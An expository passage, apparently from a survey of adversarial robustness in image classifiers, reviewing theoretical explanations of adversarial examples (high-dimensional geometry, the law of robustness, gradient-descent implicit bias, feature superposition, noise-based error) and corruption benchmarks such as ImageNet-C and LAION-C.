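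Shafahi and colleagues also show that more pixels alone don't make images easier to misclassify. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks were easier to fool on the larger images, but the researchers proved that the best possible classifier would not be. Doubling the width and height doubles both the l2 norm of every image and the perturbation needed to fool that classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely. Networks were much easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although CIFAR-10 has slightly fewer dimensions. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images and conclude that nobody can calculate the limit for real photographs without knowing their exact distribution.

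### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose a task that meets the geometric assumptions exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a small network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.4 apart.

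If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Making mistakes ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit, so on this task their fragility was about what their error rates required.

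The limit disappears if the classifier makes no mistakes. A rule that classifies points by whether they are more than 1.15 from the centre is always right and withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data. Gilmer and colleagues found a perfect solution by training a network of squared units on unlimited data. When they started the same kind of network at a perfect solution and trained it further, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared.

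Their own check on MNIST suggests that geometry doesn't force errors to lie close to the digits there. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average l2 distance from a digit to the nearest error was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, that average was only 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so a classifier has room to keep its errors far from most digits.

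Human vision is a further test of any claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. The theorems cover every way of labelling images, including a person's, and they count any change of label, even when the right answer has changed too. If natural images met the theorems' assumptions for changes as small as those that fool networks, most photographs would be that close to an image that people would label differently. But people easily read the digits that Goodfellow's group had altered, so a classifier doesn't have to fail on those images. People might still misread other images just as close to the originals. The researchers designed their changes to fool networks, and nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system to find changes that would fool people.

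### Networks with random weights

Other theorems assume almost nothing about the images but make the strong assumption that the network's weights are random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends these results from fully connected to convolutional networks. The input is a row of positions, each with d numbers. For any fixed input, with high probability there is a perturbation about 1/√d times the input's size that flips the sign of the network's output.

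The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating the numbers at every position has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, and rotated random weights are just as likely as the originals. For some types of unit, half of all rotated versions of the input give a positive output and half give a negative one. By concentration of measure, nearly every version is then close to one with the opposite sign. Daniely proves only that a small perturbation that flips the sign exists, whereas earlier work on fully connected networks showed that a single gradient step can find one.

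The theorem applies to natural images. Its guarantee is useful only when d is large, as it is for colour photographs, which have three numbers per pixel. A more important limitation is that the theorem covers untrained networks, which nobody uses for classification. The result suggests that networks may start out fragile, but it leaves open whether training would remove the fragility.

### The law of robustness

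Perhaps networks are fragile because they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting them. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the function can magnify a change in its input. For n training examples with d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they show that, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the noise,

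L ≥ √(nd/p)

A model with about n parameters may be able to fit n training examples of dimension d, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d, which is 28 for MNIST-sized images (d = 784). Reducing the constant to about 1 takes nd parameters, or 784 times as many for these images.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function, fixed in advance, fits n random labels. By concentration of measure, a smooth function has nearly the same value at most points, so it can rarely match labels that vary at random. The probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

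The theorem has three main conditions. The parameters must not be astronomically large. The labels must contain noise, and the model's training error must be below the noise level. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every smooth function of them stays close to its average, or come from a mixture of sources that each satisfy it. Bubeck and Sellke argue that this condition can hold even if images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels, and that the smaller number then replaces d. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy the condition. Without isoperimetry, according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough.

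Bubeck and Sellke estimate how many parameters a robust network needs on real data, but call their estimates highly speculative. For MNIST, with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predict a minimum of 1 to 10 million. In earlier experiments, networks became robust somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, they predict a minimum of 10 to 100 billion. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they might have been too small. But this depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, and multiplying that by their figure of 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had.

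The law only sets a minimum size, so a network can be far larger and still be fragile if training doesn't lead it to a smooth solution.

### Why gradient descent can miss robust solutions

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that this happens in networks with one hidden layer. They build on a known result about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training moves its parameters towards a solution of

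minimise ½‖θ‖² such that yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

where f is the network's score and yᵢ is +1 or −1. (Strictly, the end point satisfies the conditions for a minimum but may not be one.) Training therefore favours small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, this also puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples, but in a network it may not.

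They illustrate this with a dataset of 1,000 training examples with 1,000 inputs each, where example i has the value √1000 (about 31.6) in input i and zero everywhere else. Half the labels are +1 and half are −1. One network that fits these data has a hidden unit for each example, with a negative bias that keeps the unit at zero unless the input is close to that example. Flipping one of this network's answers requires a perturbation with an l2 norm of at least 15.8.

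If we remove the biases and halve the weights, every example still gets a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. The parameters are smaller, so this network is a better solution to the minimisation problem. But every unit is now at the threshold of responding to all the other examples. An attacker can take a positive example and add about 0.13 to each of the 500 inputs that belong to negative examples. Each of the 500 negative units then contributes 0.004, and, as in the linear classifier, these small effects add up, moving the score from +1 to −1. The perturbation's l2 norm is only 2.8.

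The theorem covers training sets whose examples are nearly at right angles to one another. One perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, changes the network's answer on every training example. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it also works on any other network of this type that gradient flow reaches, whatever its width. This would explain transfer between networks without assuming that they are similar by chance.

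Natural images don't meet the theorem's conditions, which require fewer training examples than dimensions. CIFAR-10 has far more training images than dimensions, and many of its pictures resemble one another. In simulations with random points, Vardi and colleagues found that the perturbation still worked on at least 92% of the examples when the training set was much larger than the theorem allows. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

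*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed the limit on the number of examples and proved a similar result for new data. The inputs form clusters, each with one label, whose centres are nearly at right angles. Gradient flow leads to networks that classify new points accurately but can misclassify them after a small perturbation, even though robust networks exist. This holds at any width, so extra parameters don't guarantee robustness.

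*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the cluster centres are exactly at right angles, each hidden unit's weights converge to an average of the centres of all the clusters in a class, rather than each unit detecting one cluster. An attacker can then push the input slightly against every centre at once. With d dimensions and k clusters, this reduces the perturbation needed to fool the network from the order of √d to the order of √(d/k), a tenfold drop for 100 clusters.

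In theory, training a network with labels that identify the cluster, rather than just the class, gives it the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. More detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This suggests that the fragility comes partly from coarse labels, which let a network group together things it could have told apart. But real photographs are unlikely to form clusters as neat as those in the proofs, so it is unclear how much of the fragility of image classifiers comes from averaging.

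### When the robust solution is too far away

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran identified a different obstacle, slow convergence, in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (March 2026). They studied a network with two hidden units, trained on two points at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient descent does move toward this solution, but the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps.

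The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while its denominator grows with the weights, so the boundary approaches its best position, 0. As the network becomes more confident, the loss and its gradient shrink, and the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps. In more than 10% of successful runs from a standard random start, the numerator settles at 1 or more. The denominator then has to reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of 0, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. With the usual starting biases of zero, the boundary begins at 0, and training moves it away before slowly bringing it back.

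Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only this network. The shortfall they guarantee for a standard initialization is also small, at most about 2.4% of the best margin. A shortfall this small could not explain why an almost invisible change makes a network classify a car as an ostrich. They also cite a 2025 result by Min and Vidal, who proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions for certain clustered data if the hidden units use a polynomial version of the usual activation function. The bias towards fragile solutions therefore depends on the network's design as well as on gradient descent.

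## Interference between features that share dimensions

The results on gradient descent concern networks that have enough capacity for a robust solution but don't learn one. Another explanation for brittleness is that networks have too few dimensions to represent every feature separately. A hidden layer may have only a few hundred units, while the inputs contain far more useful features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then distort one feature by making small changes to many others that overlap with it.

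In this research, a feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's values. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ (of length 1), the layer holds the sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … To read off feature j, a later layer computes

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over every other feature i

The first term is the feature itself and the sum is interference. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, every vⱼ · vᵢ is zero and so is the interference. But a layer with m dimensions can have at most m such directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

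The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from most inputs. A photograph of a cow rarely contains a violin or a traffic light, so nearly all the aᵢ are zero. But an attacker can turn on many features slightly, choosing each sign so that they all push the readout in the same direction. These small contributions add up, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

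### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose that an input consists of four numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and that the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the four numbers into two. It gives the classes directions at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in a plane, so classes 1 and 3 are opposite each other, and so are classes 2 and 4. The hidden layer then holds only two differences:

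h = (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄)

The first number is the score for class 1 and the second is the score for class 2. Classes 3 and 4 get the same two numbers with the signs reversed.

| Input | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Right answer | Hidden layer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) | 1 | (0.50, 0.30) | 1 |
| Shifted by 0.06 in the pattern (−, +, +, −) | (0.54, 0.46, 0.16, 0.04) | 1 | (0.38, 0.42) | 2 |

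The shift cuts class 1's lead over class 2 from 0.20 to 0.08 in the evidence, but in the hidden layer it turns a lead of 0.20 into a deficit of 0.04, a change twice as large. Half of that change comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between 1 and 2. With four separate dimensions, the network could compare the four numbers directly, and its answer would change only when the right answer did.

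The compression also causes mistakes when nobody is attacking the network. An input with evidence (0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0) belongs to class 1, but the hidden layer compresses this evidence to (0.20, 0.40), and the network predicts class 2. If most of the evidence values are usually zero, such inputs are rare and the network still does well on a test set.

### A formula for the best attack

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature used the weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affected it. With superposition, the weights were more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small, so an attacker could also change the reconstruction by perturbing the other features. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times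 as vulnerable to perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's size. The researchers were reluctant to guess how much this matters in practice.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classifiers that work like the four-class example but have more classes. A matrix W compresses the evidence into m dimensions, and the network then computes a score w_c · h for each class c. A perturbation δ changes the lead of a target class t over the source class s by (w_t − w_s) · Wδ. For a given l2 norm, this is largest when δ points in the direction

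Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the four-class example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1), and the formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the pattern in the table.

The researchers compared this direction with attacks found by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the perturbation within the allowed size. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The similarity was about 0 for random directions.

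This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The network is linear, so the formula is just the gradient of the lead, and a gradient search should find it however the classes are arranged. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. However, an attack that doesn't use gradients still reached a similarity of 0.55 on the largest network.

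The more informative experiments varied the amount of superposition. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. An attempt counted only if the right answer stayed the same, which is easy to check in this task. Robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension increased.

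| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Shi and colleagues object that removing the bottleneck changes the layer's width relative to the number of classes, rather than removing the overlap at a fixed width. Removing the overlap at a fixed width is impossible for all the classes at once, but Stevinson and colleagues did it for one class by forcing its direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

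### Why the same attack can fool another network

The arrangement of the directions also determines whether an attack transfers. Suppose a second network uses the same four directions but rotates them all by 30 degrees. The angles between the classes are the same, so the perturbation in the table fools this network too. A third network swaps classes 3 and 4, so that class 4 is opposite class 1. Its hidden layer holds x₁ − x₄ and x₂ − x₃, which stay at 0.50 and 0.30 under the perturbation, so the attack has no effect on this network.

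Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the training data determine which arrangement a network learns. When two classes are opposite each other, evidence for one cancels out evidence for the other, so the network does badly if they often appear together. If the classes appear independently, one arrangement is as good as another, and the network learns one of them by chance.

They tested this by training networks from different random starts on three kinds of data. In the first, the evidence for each class appeared independently. In the second, the classes came in pairs that tended to appear together. In the third, the classes formed a circle in which neighbours tended to appear together, which fixes the position of every class relative to the rest. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the average similarity between two networks' arrangements rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the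 three kinds of data, and transfer rose from 5% to 33% to 98%.

Correlations between features differ from accidental correlations, which link a cue to the label, and they do not always push features apart. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. The networks gave related words similar directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the twelve months formed a circle. This kind of interference is useful on ordinary text, so training favors keeping it.

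This account and the one based on non-robust features both attribute transfer to the data, but they give different causes for the fragility. In the toy task, every input is still good evidence after a small shift, and the network is fragile because of how it stores that evidence.

Adversarial examples transferred between the MNIST networks that Szegedy's group trained on separate halves of the data. Shared correlations could explain this, since the two halves should have nearly the same correlations. But if the halves are that similar, shared correlations can't easily explain why, at the larger perturbation size, examples transferred so much better between networks trained on the same half than between networks trained on different halves.

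### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in vision transformers. They trained the models on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The final weights give each class a direction in that layer, so they could directly measure how much the classes' directions overlap.

For each successful attack, they listed how much the perturbation raised or lowered the score of each class other than the source and target. They made a second list of the changes predicted from the overlap, w_c · (w_t − w_s). In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted. The table shows the average correlation between the two lists, along with accuracy from a related experiment with the same widths. The perturbation budget was 2/255 in the l-infinity norm.

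| Width of the inserted layer | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is strongest where the classes are most crowded. Some of this may be due to geometry alone, because in two dimensions any push that favours "car" over "truck" must point at least roughly from the truck direction towards the car direction, while in ten dimensions it can point in many other ways as well. In ResNet-50 networks, ordinary accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width while the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33, so loss of accuracy doesn't explain the trend.

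The last column counts against any claim that overlap between classes is the main cause. In the toy task, adversarial examples disappeared once each class had its own dimension. Here the ten-dimensional layer has room for all ten classes, but robust accuracy is only 13.8%. That is about 15% of the images classified correctly before the attack, compared with 20% for the two-dimensional layer. Robust accuracy stayed flat as the layer widened, while accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a symptom of low capacity, but it also means that giving the classes more room did not make the network robust. Features in earlier layers may also interfere, but this experiment measured only the last layer.

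Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can also lead networks without an inserted layer to use few dimensions. When the researchers increased it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available. The correlation between predicted and actual pushes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerability. These figures show that the structure of the attacks changed, but not that the networks became easier to fool. For the linear MNIST classifiers that Szegedy's group tested, a strong penalty on large weights instead increased the size of the perturbation needed to fool them.

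The transfer figures come from the toy task, but the image classifiers meet one condition for transfer. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged the classes similarly, for example with cats near dogs. But when a transformer pretrained on about 14 million other images was trained further on CIFAR-10, it classified nearly every picture correctly, and its classes were about evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If transfer depended only on the arrangement of classes in the last layer, attacks should transfer poorly between these transformers.

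### Is superposition the main cause?

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and say it may be secondary in networks with spare capacity. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause. They returned to toy networks that reconstruct their input, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was absent. Making features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these networks changing either superposition or vulnerability changed the other.

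Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct. Nobody knows the full list of features in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a few entries in a long list of directions. It rebuilt the values more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Under a multi-step attack, the average number of active entries in the last stage rose from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks turn on many interfering features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. They acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

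In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space. He gave a toy network 30 strong features, with values of up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and no strong ones at each of the four levels of sparsity he tested. Ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels.

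This would connect the two explanations, but the set-up makes the result likely. The perturbation budget was a tenth of the average input's size, or roughly 1 or more, which is at least five times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature also added little to the loss, which was the squared error, because an error of 6 adds 900 times as much as an error of 0.2. The task had no labels, so "non-robust" here meant faint, rather than predictive but easy to reverse.

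In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition in some networks but not others. If superposition were the main cause of brittleness, adversarial training should reduce it in all of them. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread over its entries. In networks trained to tell two classes apart, adversarial training increased this number, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it sometimes cut the number, by up to 60%, although wide networks gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while deep layers gained up to four times as many.

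Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features as a defense, while one short of capacity drops some. That might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes. But the two studies also used different measures, neither of which counts features directly. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally.

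Interference between features can't be necessary for every adversarial example, because Szegedy's group also fooled linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions.

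## Random noise and everyday image corruption

Everyday conditions can corrupt an image without anyone trying to fool a network. Cameras add grain in poor light, lenses fog up, and software compresses files. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that random noise and adversarial examples expose the same weakness. If a network makes even occasional errors in noise, they say, we should expect adversarial examples about as close to the original image as the ones researchers find.

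### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly, and the boundary with the wrong labels is flat and at a distance d from x. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every input value. The noisy image is on the wrong side of the boundary if u · z is greater than d, where z is the vector of those random numbers and u is the unit vector pointing from x to the nearest point on the boundary.

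Since u has length 1, u · z is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds d:

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 implies a boundary 0.23 away. That distance doesn't depend on the number of input values n, but the typical length of the noise is about σ√n.

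| Input values | Distance to the boundary | Typical length of the noise | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 24 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels) | 0.23 | 38.8 | 167 |

In the ImageNet case, the noise has a length of about 39, spread over 150,528 directions. Its component towards or away from the boundary is typically only about 0.1 long, for the same reason that random changes mostly cancel out in the linear explanation. If one noisy image in a hundred is misclassified, a push of 0.23 straight towards the boundary must be enough to cause an error. An attacker can apply that push without the rest of the noise. Spread evenly over the picture, the push changes each value by less than a sixth of a brightness step.

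The formula also fits the 2013 finding that noise caused no errors on MNIST, since the average adversarial perturbation there was about 16 standard deviations long. As with the two spheres, making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles the distance, here from 0.23 to 0.48. A defence called randomised smoothing uses the same relation to guarantee a minimum distance.

### How well the formula fits

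The formula depends heavily on the boundary being flat. A classifier could instead be right everywhere within a distance of 38.96 from the clean ImageNet picture and wrong everywhere beyond. It would also misclassify about 1% of the noisy pictures, but there would be no adversarial example near the clean picture. Whether errors in noise imply close adversarial examples therefore has to be tested on real networks.

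Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. The search stopped at an l2 distance of 1, so the experiment didn't test the formula beyond that distance. A better search might also have found closer errors.

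For individual images, the formula's estimate of the distance to the boundary can be rough. Noise with σ = 0.08 caused a photograph of a panda to be labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a boundary 0.246 away if the boundary is flat. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" found one 0.189 away. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If that boundary were flat too, the same noise would produce "indri" in about 38% of copies. For a CIFAR-10 image with an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, the formula gives a distance of about 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081), and the attack found an error at 0.159.

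An adversarially trained MNIST network did not follow the pattern. It resisted small l-infinity perturbations, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but makes the decision boundary far from flat.

Another theorem limits the distance to the nearest error without assuming anything about the boundary, but it applies to the noisy images rather than the clean one. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies, for μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape does better at the same error rate. All five networks that the researchers measured were already close to the limit. A network like these therefore has to misclassify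 fewer noisy images to move its errors much further from them.

The relation between errors in noise and adversarial examples makes the closeness of adversarial examples less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the decision boundary is so close. A nearby boundary causes both, so neither explains the other. The relation still gives an easy way to check defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved accuracy in noise.

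Training on noisy images helps but doesn't eliminate the errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Gaussian noise is only one of the things that can go wrong with a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images:

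| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise (as in dim light), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) |
| Blur | Out of focus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, local stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, giving 75 versions of every image. *SwordBench* (2026) points out that the damage at the highest severity often hides the object, so even an excellent classifier will make mistakes.

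Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

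ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, meaning it made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On ordinary images it made only about 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%). A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error rate on ordinary images to compare how much accuracy each loses to corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer network did better on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate in general. But larger networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

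ImageNet-C is meant only for testing, because a network trained on the same corruptions would look more robust than it is. Even a small mismatch between training and test images can matter. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has faint compression artefacts, which can also act as shortcuts. Ford and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest version of that corruption. It got 57% right when they added the noise themselves and 10% right on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on uncompressed images, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published ones, because compression removed most of the gain.

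### Scores since 2019

Image models now handle the corruptions in ImageNet-C much better than the networks of 2019 did. *DINOv3* (2025) lists an error of 19.6 for the model of that name. This could be a mean corruption error (mCE), which would be about a quarter of ResNet-50's, or a plain error rate, which would be only 8 points above the model's 11.6% error on ordinary ImageNet images.

It is less clear that models have become better at handling unfamiliar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that image collections from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them has seen these corruptions before. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and reduced the task to 16 broad classes. A large model trained on web images scored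 99.8% on the undistorted pictures, 88.2% when a checkerboard pattern changed their brightness, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information for much higher accuracy.

The best of the 58 models that Li and colleagues compared did about as well as the best of 19 human observers, or better, on most distortions. People did better on the strongest version of a distortion that broke the picture into bent vertical lines. Models and people made different mistakes, and the researchers suspect that models rely partly on the background. If so, ImageNet-C has a weakness too, because it damages a cow and the grass around it together but never separates them, so a network that relies on the grass can still get a good score.

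Models that answer questions about images also tolerate some noise. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a large language model with an added vision component, on exam-style questions with pictures. Noise with σ = 0.1, the level in the worked example, did not measurably reduce accuracy, but σ = 0.25 reduced it by 5.6 percentage points and σ = 0.5 by 9.4 points. These figures probably understate the effect on vision, since a model can answer some questions of this kind from the text alone.

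Noise may no longer be the most damaging corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on 49 corruptions, and on one set of questions, enlarging a low-resolution picture and stretching small regions of a picture did the most damage. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six industry-scale models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, including compression and changes in brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small vision transformers, running in a mode that saves computation, got only about half the images right on one newer set of corruptions at full severity and just over 40% on another.

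### Does training on one corruption help with another?

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found a more complicated pattern when they compared four ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10. One was AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image changes. They removed its brightness and contrast changes because those were also in the test. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

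| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

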